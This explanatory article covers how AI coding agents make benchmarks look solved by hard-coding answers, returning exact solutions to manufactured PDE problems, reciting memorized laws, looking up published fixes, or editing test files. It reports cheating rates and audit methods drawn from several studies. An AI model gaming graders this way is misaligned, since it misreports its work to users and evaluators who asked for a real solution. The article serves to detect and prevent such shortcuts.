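# Circular validation in AI-written code: how hard-coded answers and shortcuts make a benchmark look solved

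## How a program can score perfectly without learning from the data

Circular validation means testing a program against answers that come from the same source as the program's own content. The two must agree, so their agreement is not evidence that the program works. This fault matters more now that language models write code and automatic graders score it in bulk. When a task requires a program that learns a rule from data, a submission can earn full marks because the rule was already in its source code.

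### Coding agents and the benchmarks that score them

A large language model takes in text and produces text, including program code and the commands that run it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which the model chooses its actions and their order, instead of following a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the model in a loop, executes its commands and feeds back the results. A coding agent has tools that let it read and write files and run programs. Given a table of measurements, it can write code to fit a statistical model, run that code, read the output and revise. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluators always test the model and harness together, so a score measures their combined performance.

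A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The agent submits code, and a grader compares the code's output with a reference, the correct output held by the evaluator. In software repair, the comparison is usually a set of tests that the code passes or fails. In numerical work, the grader measures how far the predictions are from the true values. Evaluators often use a held-out test, which the agent cannot see while it writes its code.

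*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a benchmark result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates that the agent has solved the task.

Reference answers are hard to find because nobody knows the exact law behind most real data. Many designers therefore choose a generator, which is a rule, equation or program that produces both the data and the correct answers. They then know the truth exactly and can set the amount of noise. Sometimes there is no alternative, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which concerns tools that split a neural network's internal activity into separate features. The true features are available only in an artificial model, and the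 one used here has 16,384 planted in it.

*AllotNet* (2026) places the method in a long statistical tradition called parameter recovery, in which researchers plant a number in artificial data, run the estimator, and check whether it recovers the number. The test works only if the estimator has no access to the number except through the data. An agent that writes the estimator may well have access to the number from the task description or its training.

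### Two programs with the same score

Suppose a benchmark draws pairs of numbers a and b and computes y = 3a − 2b. The agent must write a program that learns the relation from examples and predicts y for new pairs. The training table has three rows: (1, 1) gives 1, (2, 1) gives 4, and (1, 3) gives −3.

Program A fits y = pa + qb by regression, choosing the values of p and q that minimize the squared error on the training rows. The first two rows give p + q = 1 and 2p + q = 4, so p = 3 and q = −2. These values also fit the last row, since 3 − 6 = −3. Program B is a single line, `return 3*a - 2*b`, and never reads the table. Its 3 and −2 are a hard-coded answer, meaning that the author wrote them into the program in advance instead of estimating them from data.

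The grader scores both programs with R², which is 1 minus the program's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect program gets 1.0, and one that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score. After the first round, the evaluator changes the generator to y = 5a + b, supplies new training rows, and runs both programs again with the same code.

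| Test pair (a, b) | Reference, y = 3a − 2b | A | B | Reference, y = 5a + b | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | −6 | −6 | −6 | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| R² | | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 1.0 | −1.48 |

A larger held-out test would not have exposed program B. B would still score 1.0 on a million fresh pairs from the original generator, because it contains the generator rather than a copy of particular rows. The grading correctly accepted B's first-round predictions, so outcome validity holds. Task validity fails, because a program with no ability to learn solved a learning task.

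The rerun has to include the fitting step. If the agent had run program A once and submitted only the resulting 3 and −2, the submission would be identical to program B and would fail the rerun in the same way, even though its constants came from data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a submission much like this on a task in quantum error correction. By default, it returned a stored result. The file also contained the search that had apparently produced the result, but the search ran only if a switch was set, and nobody set it during grading.

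### What a perfect score is evidence for

Take the two explanations of a perfect score, that the program learned the rule and that the rule was built in. By Bayes' rule, the score shifts the odds between them by a single factor, the likelihood ratio:

P(learned | score) / P(built in | score) = [P(learned) / P(built in)] × [P(score | learned) / P(score | built in)]

In the toy example, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the score does not change the odds that the program learned the rule rather than had it built in. An evaluator who thought learning was four times as likely as a built-in rule before the test should still think so afterward. The score only rules out a program that neither learned the rule nor contained it.

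*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and one with the answer key. It calls capability and leakage "observationally equivalent" as long as only the score is public. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability. In terms of the ratio, the benchmark designer has to keep P(score | built in) small.

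When the training data are noisy, a pass can be very weak evidence against learning. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) tests programs that search for formulas, adds noise to the training values, and counts a formula as recovered if R² exceeds 0.99 on noiseless test data. In the harder of its two settings, the noise has a standard deviation one third as large as that of the target. With 100 training rows at that noise level, program A would average an R² of about 0.998 and pass roughly 99 times in 100, while program B would pass every time. The likelihood ratio of a pass, for A relative to B, is therefore about 0.99.

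The raw error distinguishes program A from program B much better than the pass mark does. An estimate from noisy data almost never exactly matches the true coefficients, so program A has a small error and program B has none. Fei and colleagues report a real case in which the task was to learn the dynamics of Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with one forcing constant F, from noisy and sparse observations. The submission contained the Lorenz-96 equations and solved them with the same forcing constant, F = 8, and time step that had been used to generate the benchmark's data. (It also fitted F, but this only confirmed the value already in the code.) Its error was 0.0, compared with 0.21 for the published result it had to beat. The benchmark's judge marked the run invalid. When the data is noisy, an error of exactly zero should make an evaluator less confident that the program learned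 from it.

A rerun on changed data helps show whether a program learned, because a program that learns is more likely to pass than one with the old rule built in. If the first passes the changed task 99 times in 100 and the second passes once in 100, a pass is 99 times as likely from a program that learns. Odds of 4 to 1 that the program learned then become 396 to 1 after a pass.

Circular validation can happen even when no test items leak. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes a case involving Korean dialects. The pipeline that produced the training data and the metric that scored the results drew on the same inventory of dialect features, so the measured score came out too high even though no test sentence reached the system and no annotator left an accidental clue. For dialect data made by fixed rules, the two inventories overlapped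 completely.

Fei and colleagues use the term more loosely, for evaluating a model on its own synthetic output or relying on unintended shortcuts, which are any ways to earn the score without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. They found this pattern in 69.0% of 800 research runs by eight pairings of harness and model. Because the definition is so broad, the 69.0% is not a rate of hard-coded answers. The figure also depends on an automated judge. On 50 runs, the judge's agreement with human experts was good across all failure patterns together (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but there is no separate figure for this pattern.

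Shao and colleagues measure score inflation as the score with a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Their paired comparisons gave values from 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale where 1 is full marks. A score can be worthless as evidence even when its inflation is zero. For example, an agent that submits program B might have been able to write program A, which would also have scored 1.0, but the run did not show that it could.

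### Built in, memorised, looked up, tampered with

Discussions of suspicious scores tend to confuse several problems, including answers built into the code and answers memorised in training. Anyone who opens program B can see the 3 and the −2, but nobody can tell by reading a file whether the model that wrote it had memorised the answer. *LeakScale* (2026) shows that a score can reflect such earlier exposure as well as ability, and that the effect extends beyond the exact wording of the test items. Keeping the test private is a weak defence. Angulo and colleagues argue that it stops only the items themselves from leaking, while the documents behind them, events that have since settled the answer, and the general pattern the items follow can still leak. If y = 3a − 2b were a standard textbook example, a new private test built on it would have the same weakness as an old public one.

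A model can look up an answer during the run instead of working it out. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman class this as solution contamination. In one of CAISI's examples, OpenAI's model o3 had to fix a bug in a software library and downloaded a newer version that already contained the fix. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

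When agents tamper with the grader, for example by editing the test files used to check their code, they change only how a submission is graded and don't supply an answer.

One case can belong under two headings, because an agent can get an answer from memory or lookup and then write it into the source code. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts any input in order. The best network, with 60 comparisons, was public. The agent wrote out that network and received full marks, though the record of its work contained no search of its own. The submission was a hard-coded answer whether the agent remembered the network or looked it up.

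CAISI classifies hard-coding, where code contains the specific values a test checks, as grader gaming because such code passes the tests without doing the task. Hard-coding fits awkwardly in that category because the grader works as designed. The problem is in the submitted code, so a more secure grader running the same tests would also pass it.

### Intent is a separate question

A benchmark score can be invalid without any attempt to cheat. According to NIST, validity depends on whether a solution departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. Shao and colleagues add that ordinary searching, caching or reading of files can invalidate a score even when it follows every rule. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent based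 on GPT-4o at 35%, because some requests were impossible by design and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

Program B may be sound engineering, but that does not justify its score, because the task was to learn the dynamics from observations. The program is exact, fast and needs no data, and an engineer who knew the rule would write the same line. The agent in the Lorenz-96 case similarly defended its method in its notes as "ordinary model identification". Angulo and colleagues make the same distinction, counting prior access to an answer as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability.

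Auditors still have reason to ask about intent, because an agent that hides a shortcut raises concerns that an agent with a naive method does not. The audit procedure in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, first checks for hard-coded values and then examines the transcript for signs of deliberate manipulation.

### History

The problem is much older than coding agents. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Clever Hans, a Berlin horse famous for doing arithmetic, was responding to involuntary movements by the people questioning it. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for the equivalent in neural networks, such as an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. Researchers call satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose "specification gaming". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and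 colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, many of them examples of specification gaming. It is a sequel to a 2020 collection from artificial evolution.

*CheatBench* (2026), which was designed to measure how often agents take such shortcuts, found overall cheating rates among nine agents from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Reminders in the task prompt, such as "Don't cheat!", could lower the rates substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after a reminder to submit its own work.

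## Differential equations: returning the exact solution without solving

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its own rates of change. Engineers use these equations to model heat, sound, fluid flow and the bending of materials. Few realistic ones have a solution that can be written as a formula, so engineers write solvers, programs that compute approximate values of the function at points on a grid. Coding agents now write solvers too. To get reference values for testing them, benchmark designers often choose a solution first and derive the problem from it. An agent can then sometimes work backward from the problem to the solution without solving the equation.

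### Making a problem from its answer

The older way to test a solver was to run it on an equation with a known exact solution. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, points out that few such solutions exist when the geometry or physics is complicated. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester instead picks a formula, substitutes it into the equation, and works out which source term and boundary values would make it the exact solution. Roy calls this the "backward problem".

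Engineers devised the method to find bugs. Salari and Knupp recommend it in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* because it can expose any coding mistake that affects how fast a solver's error shrinks on finer grids. The source term revealed the formula, but this did not matter to them because the solver already existed and its programmers had no reason to put the formula in it. But a coding agent sees the source term before it writes its solver.

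The source term in a differential equation can give away the exact solution. Let u(x) be the steady temperature along a rod from x = 0 to x = 1 whose ends stay at zero, and let f(x), the source term, be the heat supplied at each point. The equation is −u″ = f. The tester picks u = sin(πx). Differentiating this twice gives −π² sin(πx), so f = π² sin(πx). The agent receives f and the zero boundary values and has to find u. If it knows that differentiating a sine twice gives a multiple of the same sine, it can find u by dividing f by π².

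An honest solver divides the rod into steps of length h = 0.1 and replaces the second derivative with differences between neighbouring points:

(−u₍ⱼ₋₁₎ + 2uⱼ − u₍ⱼ₊₁₎) / h² = fⱼ

This gives nine equations for the nine interior points. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois show that a sine wave also satisfies these grid equations, but with the factor π² = 9.870 replaced by (2/h²)(1 − cos πh) = 9.789. The solver therefore returns 9.870/9.789 times sin(πx), which is about 0.83% too high at every point. A program that just returns sin(πx) has only rounding error.

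The table compares the solver with two shortcut programs on three versions of the problem. One shortcut always returns sin(πx), and the other divides the source term by π². Each entry is a relative error, the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the exact solution.

| Source term f | Exact solution | Solver, h = 0.1 | Returns sin(πx) | Returns f/π² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
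| π² sin(πx) | sin(πx) | 0.83% | 0 | 0 |
| 2π² sin(πx) | 2 sin(πx) | 0.83% | 50% | 0 |
| π² sin(πx) + 2π² sin(2πx) | sin(πx) + ½ sin(2πx) | 1.7% | 45% | 134% |

Doubling the source term exposes the first shortcut but not the second. Because the equation is linear, doubling f doubles the correct solution u, and it also doubles f/π². Adding a second sine wave, sin(2πx), exposes both shortcuts. Differentiating this wave twice gives a factor of 4π² instead of π², so dividing everything by π² makes the second wave four times too large. The solver's error rises slightly because the coarse grid represents the shorter wave less accurately, but its answer is still roughly right.

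The method of manufactured solutions already includes a check that can catch this, though it wasn't designed to. Roy's procedure runs the solver on several grids and checks that the error falls at the rate the theory predicts, which he calls the most rigorous of the standard tests. In the rod example, halving the step should cut the error by a factor of about four, and the error does fall from 0.83% to 0.21%. A program that returns sin(πx) would not show this decrease, because it has no discretization error.

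Benchmarks for agents often keep the manufactured solution but drop this test. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) contains 645 tasks, most of them manufactured. Its designers withhold the solution formula but give the agent the source terms and boundary conditions derived from it. A submission passes if it runs, finishes in time and has a small enough error, so a program that recovered the formula would pass. According to the survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), CFDLLMBench also checks whether a generated program converges as its grid or time step gets finer.

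### What the passing programs did

Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, measured how often an agent returns the exact solution instead of solving the equation. Their benchmark, PDEViBench, has 290 tasks on partial differential equations, which involve rates of change with respect to more than one variable. The tasks come from six families: Poisson, Helmholtz, heat, wave, Burgers (a simple nonlinear model of fluid flow) and linear elasticity. All but 20 use manufactured solutions.

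OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2, attempted each task five times. The prompt gave the source term, the boundary values and, for time-dependent problems, the initial state. An accompanying guide prescribed a finite-difference solver like the one for the rod, but the prompt did not forbid working out the exact solution. A run on a manufactured task passed if the program returned an array of the right form, took at most 30 seconds on average and had a relative error of at most 1%.

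Of the 1,450 runs, 1,162 passed. For each passing program, Linghu and Wang traced the returned values back to the computation that produced them. They found that 1,037 programs had solved the equation, 120 had evaluated the exact solution directly, and five had run a solver but returned the exact solution in its place. Counting only the 1,037 lowers the success rate from 80.1% to 71.5%.

The five mixed programs are the hardest to spot at a glance because they contain a real call to a solver. One of them solved a single equation in one unknown and then returned the exact solution. Linghu and Wang's definition also covers a program that puts the exact solution into its own grid equations, computes the source term they would need, and then solves the equations with that source term. For the rod, such a program would use sin(πx) to compute the source term 9.789 sin(πx), then solve to get sin(πx)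 back. The program really does solve a linear system, but it can only recover the solution it started with, much as the Lorenz-96 submission "fitted" a forcing constant that was already in its code.

### Which tasks looked hard, and which prompt looked better

Of the 125 shortcuts, 63 were among the 179 passes on the wave equation and 28 were among the 196 on Burgers' equation. None were among the 48 passes on linear elasticity.

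Linghu and Wang ran a regression to find which task features predict the share of attempts that pass. The coefficient for Burgers tasks, compared with the other five families, was 0.170 when they counted every pass and 0.109 when they counted only real solutions. The coefficient for how fully a task prescribes the numerical method rose from 0.087 to 0.141. They conclude that ordinary scoring makes Burgers tasks look easier than they are and understates how much a prescribed method helps.

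Their own follow-up casts doubt on that conclusion. They reran all 290 tasks with a prompt that required the agent to solve the equation numerically and forbade it from evaluating the exact solution. Every pass in this rerun was a numerical solution, yet the two coefficients were 0.178 and 0.088, almost the same as under ordinary scoring in the first run. The stricter score counts a shortcut as a failure, which is misleading when the agent could have solved the task, as it usually could. Of the 125 runs that had returned the exact solution, 107 passed by solving the equation once the prompt ruled out the shortcut.

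The two ways of scoring also rank the two prompts in opposite orders. The prohibition gave 1,137 passes, or 78.4%, which is slightly worse than the original prompt's 80.1% by the ordinary score but clearly better than its 71.5% by the stricter score. A team choosing by the ordinary score would have picked the original prompt, under which a tenth of the passing programs solved nothing.

Score inflation is therefore only 1.7 percentage points (80.1% versus 78.4%). The larger gap of 8.6 points is the share of runs that passed without any evidence that the agent could solve the equation. The agent may have taken the shortcut more often where it would have struggled. Of the runs that had used it, 14% failed when the shortcut was prohibited, compared with 5% of the runs that had solved the equation the first time.

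### Error size, code reading and reruns

The quickest check was the size of the error. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that evaluates the exact formula has a relative error close to 10⁻¹⁶. A real solver's grid adds an error that is normally many orders of magnitude larger. All 125 shortcuts had relative errors below 10⁻¹⁴, and none of the 1,037 solvers did.

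That cut-off would miss a program that added a little noise to the exact solution, so Linghu and Wang also examined programs with ordinary errors. An automatic classifier traced the returned array back through each program's assignments. Two experts in numerical methods independently read 250 programs, half from below the cut-off and half from above it. They agreed on 96% of the labels, and a third expert settled the rest. All 125 programs they read from above the cut-off were real solvers.

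Reading the code worked much less well on 90 complicated programs, for which the classifier could not determine where the returned values came from. Only five of these came from the main experiment, and the rest from later ones. The two experts agreed that 42 of the 90 were invalid and disagreed about 47.

Linghu and Wang settled all 90 by running the programs on changed data, as with the second sine wave in the rod example. For a task with exact solution u, they chose a new solution v = u + w/2, where w has a different pattern from u but leaves the boundary conditions intact. They worked out the source term, boundary values and initial state for v, and edited only the lines of the program that held those data. A program passed if its new error was at most the larger of the usual limit and ten times its original error. For the rod, with w = sin(2πx), the limit would be 8.3%, so the solver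 would pass with an error of 1.7% and the shortcuts would fail with errors of 45% and 134%.

A program that failed might still be a real solver that relied on some regularity in the original data, so Linghu and Wang ran it again on new data that kept the regularity and changed the rest. If it failed again, they counted it as returning the exact solution. They had first tested this procedure on 40 programs whose workings they already knew and on five deceptive ones they had written, which read the data and ran a solver but then mixed the old answer into the result. The procedure classified all 45 correctly.

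None of the 90 complicated programs returned the exact solution without solving the problem. Sixty-two solved the changed problem outright, including 15 of the 42 that both experts had called invalid. The other 28 worked only on problems that shared some structure with the original task. Thirteen computed one component of a two-component answer and returned half of it as the other component, because that was the ratio in the original task. Eight wrote their output with the x and y directions swapped, which made no difference when the data were symmetric. Six assumed that the source term varied around a ring in a single wave pattern, and one relied on how the source term varied over time.

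In the programs that the experts disagreed about, the code contained the exact formula but used it only to compute the source term and the initial state. A reader who sees the formula there can easily mistake it for the program's output. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that running the code also helps language models judge whether a solver's physics is valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, became 9.3 percentage points more accurate when it could run the code. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 1.9 points, because it was already right 93% of the time from reading alone.

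It is debatable whether the 28 narrow programs should pass. Linghu and Wang accept them because each computes its answer from the data in the task. But a program that always returns half of one component as the other would be dangerous in an engineering library, and the rod program that returns f/π² is not very different. The choice matters most when the agent gets little guidance. In an experiment with a minimal guide and a newer model, GPT-5.5, 76 of 128 programs passed, but only 54 would have passed if every program had to handle the changed problem.

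### When a tiny error is innocent

A near-zero error points to a shortcut only if the reference is the exact solution. Linghu and Wang also built 32 tasks whose answers have no formula, and computed the references with their own finite-difference solver. Two agents made 128 attempts at these tasks, and 24 of the resulting programs matched the reference to within 10⁻¹⁰. These matches were legitimate, because the programs set up grid equations equivalent to the ones that produced the reference and so had the same small errors.

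In the rod example, suppose the evaluator stores the solver's output, 1.0083 sin(πx), as the reference. A program that actually solves the equation with the same step then has an error of zero, while the program that just returns sin(πx) is off by 0.82%. An auditor who applied the 10⁻¹⁴ rule here would wrongly flag the program that solved the equation.

### Forbidding the shortcut

Linghu and Wang kept the prohibition in every later PDEViBench experiment, with several agents and models, and none of the 7,845 passing programs returned the exact solution. They told the agents not to evaluate the exact solution even if they could infer it from the data, and warned that a near-zero error from a formula would fail a method check.

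Similar instructions have worked less well in software engineering. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) told three models to write their own bug fixes instead of looking up or recalling the published ones. On the benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, with network access, the share of runs that attempted a shortcut fell from 60.7–90.1%, depending on the model, to 9.8–14.2%. They conclude that instructions can complement technical isolation but cannot replace it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that the effect of instructions varied widely by model. On its conflicting version of the LiveCodeBench programming tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. The strictest prompt cut this to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 33% for o3.

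The difference may exist because the agents in PDEViBench could usually solve the equations, so they gave up little by obeying the instruction. The experiments do not test this. An agent that cannot solve a problem has more to gain from ignoring the same prohibition.

Linghu and Wang tested whether showing Codex the exact solution would make it use the shortcut again. Codex, now running GPT-5.6-sol, attempted 64 manufactured tasks twice with the solution in the prompt and twice without it, and was told each time to solve numerically. All 128 runs with the solution passed, as did 126 of the 128 without it, and all 256 programs were numerical solvers.

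The two failures came from a benchmark error in a Helmholtz task, where the source term shown to the agent had the wrong sign. Without the printed solution, the agent's programs correctly solved the problem as stated and got the negative of the reference, for a relative error of about 2. With it, they instead solved the equation that the printed solution satisfied, and passed. So a program can be a working numerical solver and still pass only because the answer was in the prompt. When Linghu and Wang corrected the sign, all four new runs passed.

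The same mistake affects 10 Helmholtz tasks in the main experiment. Another 20 tasks in that experiment had references built for a slightly different shape than the task described, and no run passed any of them. Leaving out all 30 tasks raises the ordinary success rate to 89.2% and the stricter one to 79.7%, so the gap widens slightly to 9.5 percentage points.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

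An evaluator can avoid relying on the agent's obedience by using problems whose answers the agent cannot recover. The 32 tasks without a formula were of this kind. They included heat flow through uneven materials and Poisson's equation on an L-shaped region, and only the evaluator had the reference solutions. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each task twice. All 128 programs solved the equation numerically and passed. The prompt still included the prohibition, but these tasks had no exact formula to return.

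Linghu and Wang then asked for programs that take a problem description as input, so that they could rerun the code without editing it. This is a stricter rerun, and it depends on choosing the right changes to the problem. Three of their changes were simple: a source term 1.35 times as strong, a higher boundary value and a finer grid. Others altered the structure of the problem, for instance by moving the corner of the L-shaped region or changing how strongly the material's properties varied.

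To see which changes to a problem catch which shortcuts, the researchers wrote their own programs for each of the 32 tasks. One was a general solver. Another stored the original solution and the response to a unit change at the boundary, then combined the two to fit the new numbers. For a linear equation, this gives the right answer when the change only strengthens the source or raises the boundary value. The rest returned the old answer in various ways. The table gives the number of runs that passed.

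| Constructed program | Original | Stronger source | Higher boundary value | Finer grid | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solver | 32/32 | 32/32 | 32/32 | 32/32 | 64/64 |
| Stored solution, rescaled and shifted | 32/32 | 32/32 | 32/32 | 32/32 | 0/64 |
| Runs a solver, returns the old answer | 32/32 | 0/32 | 0/32 | 32/32 | 24/64 |
| Returns the old answer directly (two versions, each) | 32/32 | 0/32 | 0/32 | 0/32 | 0/64 |

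The second program is a more sophisticated version of f/π². It passes every simple change but fails every structural one. The structural failures are partly by design, because Linghu and Wang kept a structural change only if the best possible combination of the two stored fields would miss the new reference by at least twice the allowed error. The third program shows why they also needed the simple changes. It passed 24 of the 64 structural tests but failed whenever the source or the boundary value changed.

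Only 34 of the agents' own 64 attempts passed the original task, but all 34 then passed every change. Many of the failures had ordinary causes. In one family of 16 attempts, every program used an approximation that was too inaccurate on the coarse grid, and all 16 passed on a finer one. In another, Linghu and Wang had left part of the source term out of the task description. Four programs passed anyway because the agent had taken the missing definition from code written in other runs. This is also a leak, and Linghu and Wang base their conclusion on the other 30 passing programs.

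### Agent or benchmark

Linghu and Wang call the shortcut "a property of the benchmark as much as of the agent", because the agent can recover the solution from a manufactured task. On this view, the 8.6-point gap measures how often the agent used a shortcut that the task allowed. They recommend reporting both scores, using references that the agent cannot recover from the task, and rerunning accepted programs on changed problems.

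That 107 of the 125 runs succeeded without the shortcut supports them. But even under the original prompt, the agent had a guide that prescribed a finite-difference method, and in 120 runs it instead submitted a program that just evaluated a formula. Nobody had forbidden this, but a user who asked for a solver and received one of these programs could reasonably complain about the agent as well.

The figure of one pass in ten comes from a single agent and model, because Linghu and Wang ran the original prompt only with Codex and GPT-5.2. Their later experiments changed the agent, the model and the prompt together, so the two researchers cannot tell whether newer models would take the shortcut more or less often. They also ran the changed-data test on only 135 programs. For 907 of the 1,037 solvers in the main experiment, the label comes from the automatic classifier alone, which might mislabel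 a program written to disguise its method. The tasks without a formula cover only four kinds of two-dimensional problem, which are much simpler than the three-dimensional simulations engineers run.

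## Equation discovery: known laws recalled and then confirmed by fitting

Equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, searches for a formula that describes a set of measurements. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as y = pa + qb, and finds the best values of p and q. Symbolic regression must also find the form, including which variables matter, whether to multiply or divide them, and whether to include terms such as a square or a sine. Older programs search with no knowledge of the subject. PySR, for example, mutates formulas and keeps those that fit best, while SINDy picks a few terms from a long fixed list. A language model can shorten the search by suggesting formulas from its training data. This is often useful, but a formula that fits may then come mostly from the training data rather than the measurements.

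### From a remembered law to a fitted constant

*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model writes an equation as a short program with free constants. An evaluator runs the program, fits the constants to the data and returns a score, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt.

Suppose the data table has columns labelled m1, m2, r and F. The labels suggest two masses, a distance and a force, so the model writes Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m1·m2/r². The optimiser adjusts G until the error is close to zero, and the agent reports that it has discovered the law from the data. But the agent used the data only to find the value of G. The product of the masses and the square of the distance came from the model's memory, and the agent never compared them with other formulas.

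This is a confirmatory identification step. Such a step uses fitting or selection to check or tune a structure the program already contains, so it looks like discovery from data. The Lorenz-96 submission did the same when it fitted only the forcing constant.

Such a fit still tests whether the recalled law matches the data. Newton's formula would have fitted badly if the table had described springs instead of planets. The agent can test the law more strictly by replacing the exponent 2 with a free constant n, because the fit could then give 2.3 and contradict the textbook. But a program that can only adjust n cannot find a force that also depends on temperature.

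A fitting or selection step is evidence of discovery only if it could have rejected a wrong structure and could have found a structure that the program did not already contain. The first requirement is the likelihood-ratio argument again, since a good fit is weak evidence when a wrong structure would have fitted equally well. The second matters because a program can be very good at choosing among known laws and still be unable to find a new one.

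### A program that stores three laws

In the toy benchmark, program A learned its coefficients from the data, but it had the form y = pa + qb built in. Program C stores three forms: pa + qb, pa² + qb, and pab + q. It fits p and q for each form and returns the one with the smallest training error.

The table shows the results for five generators. The training pairs, (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the test pairs, (4, 5), (2, 0) and (0, 3), are the same as before.

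| Generator | What program C returns | R² on training rows | R² on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a − 2b | 3a − 2b | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5a + b | 5a + b | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a² + 4b | a² + 4b | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2ab + 1 | 2ab + 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6a − b² | 7.4a − 3.4b | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Program C passes the rerun on 5a + b that exposed program B. It also picks the right form every time when that form is one of the three it stores, which looks even more like learning. The last generator uses a form that isn't stored, and the program returns a tidy but wrong formula that fits the training rows very well. With a cut-off for error on fresh data, the program could reject all three stored forms, but it still could not find the correct one.

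If a benchmark draws all its laws from the three stored forms, program C scores 100%. To expose the program, the evaluator has to change the form of the law, because changing only the coefficients will not expose it. Similarly, in Linghu and Wang's experiments, a stronger source term did not expose the program that rescaled a stored solution.

An evaluator can open program C and count the stored forms, but nobody can list the formulas that a language model learned in training. An evaluator who writes a "fourth law" therefore cannot be certain that it was absent from the model's training data.

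### Rewriting the textbook

The standard test for equation discovery has been the Feynman benchmark, a set of 100 physics equations. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, argue that language models often solve these problems by reciting a memorized equation cued by the variable names and problem description. When they sampled formulas from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, its error on the Feynman problems fell sharply within the first few attempts. They take this as a sign of recall, because a search guided by the data should improve gradually.

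Their replacement has 239 problems of two kinds. For the first kind, which has 111 problems, the designers took a Feynman equation, solved it for one of its inputs, and asked for that formula instead. The law of gravitation could become a formula for distance, r = √(G·m1·m2/F). They kept the rearranged equations about as complex as the originals, so extra length does not explain any added difficulty. They also dropped problems that a language model could answer without seeing the data.

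The other 128 problems (36 in chemistry, 24 in biology, 43 in physics and 25 in materials science) add an invented term to a familiar one. For example, the rate at which a substance A disappears in a chemical reaction might combine the textbook term −kA with an unusual one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The designers used GPT-4o to generate the terms, checked that a numerical solver could handle each combined equation, and then used GPT-4o again to assess whether the equation was new. Two subject experts then reviewed the remaining equations for plausibility.

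In the first results, the best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations, and the best score on the invented ones was 28.1%. This measure, symbolic accuracy, ignores the values of the constants. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130 problems.

Shojaee and colleagues also asked three models for equations without showing them any data, so no correct answer could have come from the data. GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of the rearranged equations right, even though the designers had tried to remove problems that models could solve this way. On the invented equations, it got 4.5% right in physics and none in the other three fields, and the other two models got none right in any field. One weakness in the design was that a model related to GPT-4o might guess terms that GPT-4o had invented, but GPT-4o-mini rarely did so here.

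Zhao and colleagues use a looser measure in more recent work, counting a problem as solved if the predictions are within 1% of the true values after the worst 5% of predictions are discarded. By that measure, their system raised the average on the invented equations from 25.8% to 48.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are not comparable with the 28.1%, because a formula can predict well but have the wrong form. The main scores also average performance on the training and validation data, so they are a weaker measure of performance on new data than a held-out test would be. The models tested have only 4 or 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current systems.

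The same results suggest that the rearranged equations may still reward recall. A model that has memorized the law of gravitation can derive the formula for distance by algebra, and a good fit to the data then confirms it. Asking Llama-3.1-8B for equations without any elaborate search solved 34.2% of the rearranged problems but an average of only 7.7% of the invented ones. The full system's search raised the score on the rearranged problems only to 40.5%, but accounted for most of the score on the invented ones.

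### Taking away the names

LLM-SRBench changes the law but keeps the description, because its designers want models to use scientific knowledge. In the opposite control, an evaluator keeps the law and the numbers but hides the description by replacing names such as "prey" and "predator" with x₀ and x₁ and removing the name of the system and any technical terms from the prompt. If the score collapses, much of it depended on the names, as it can in benchmarks of causal discovery.

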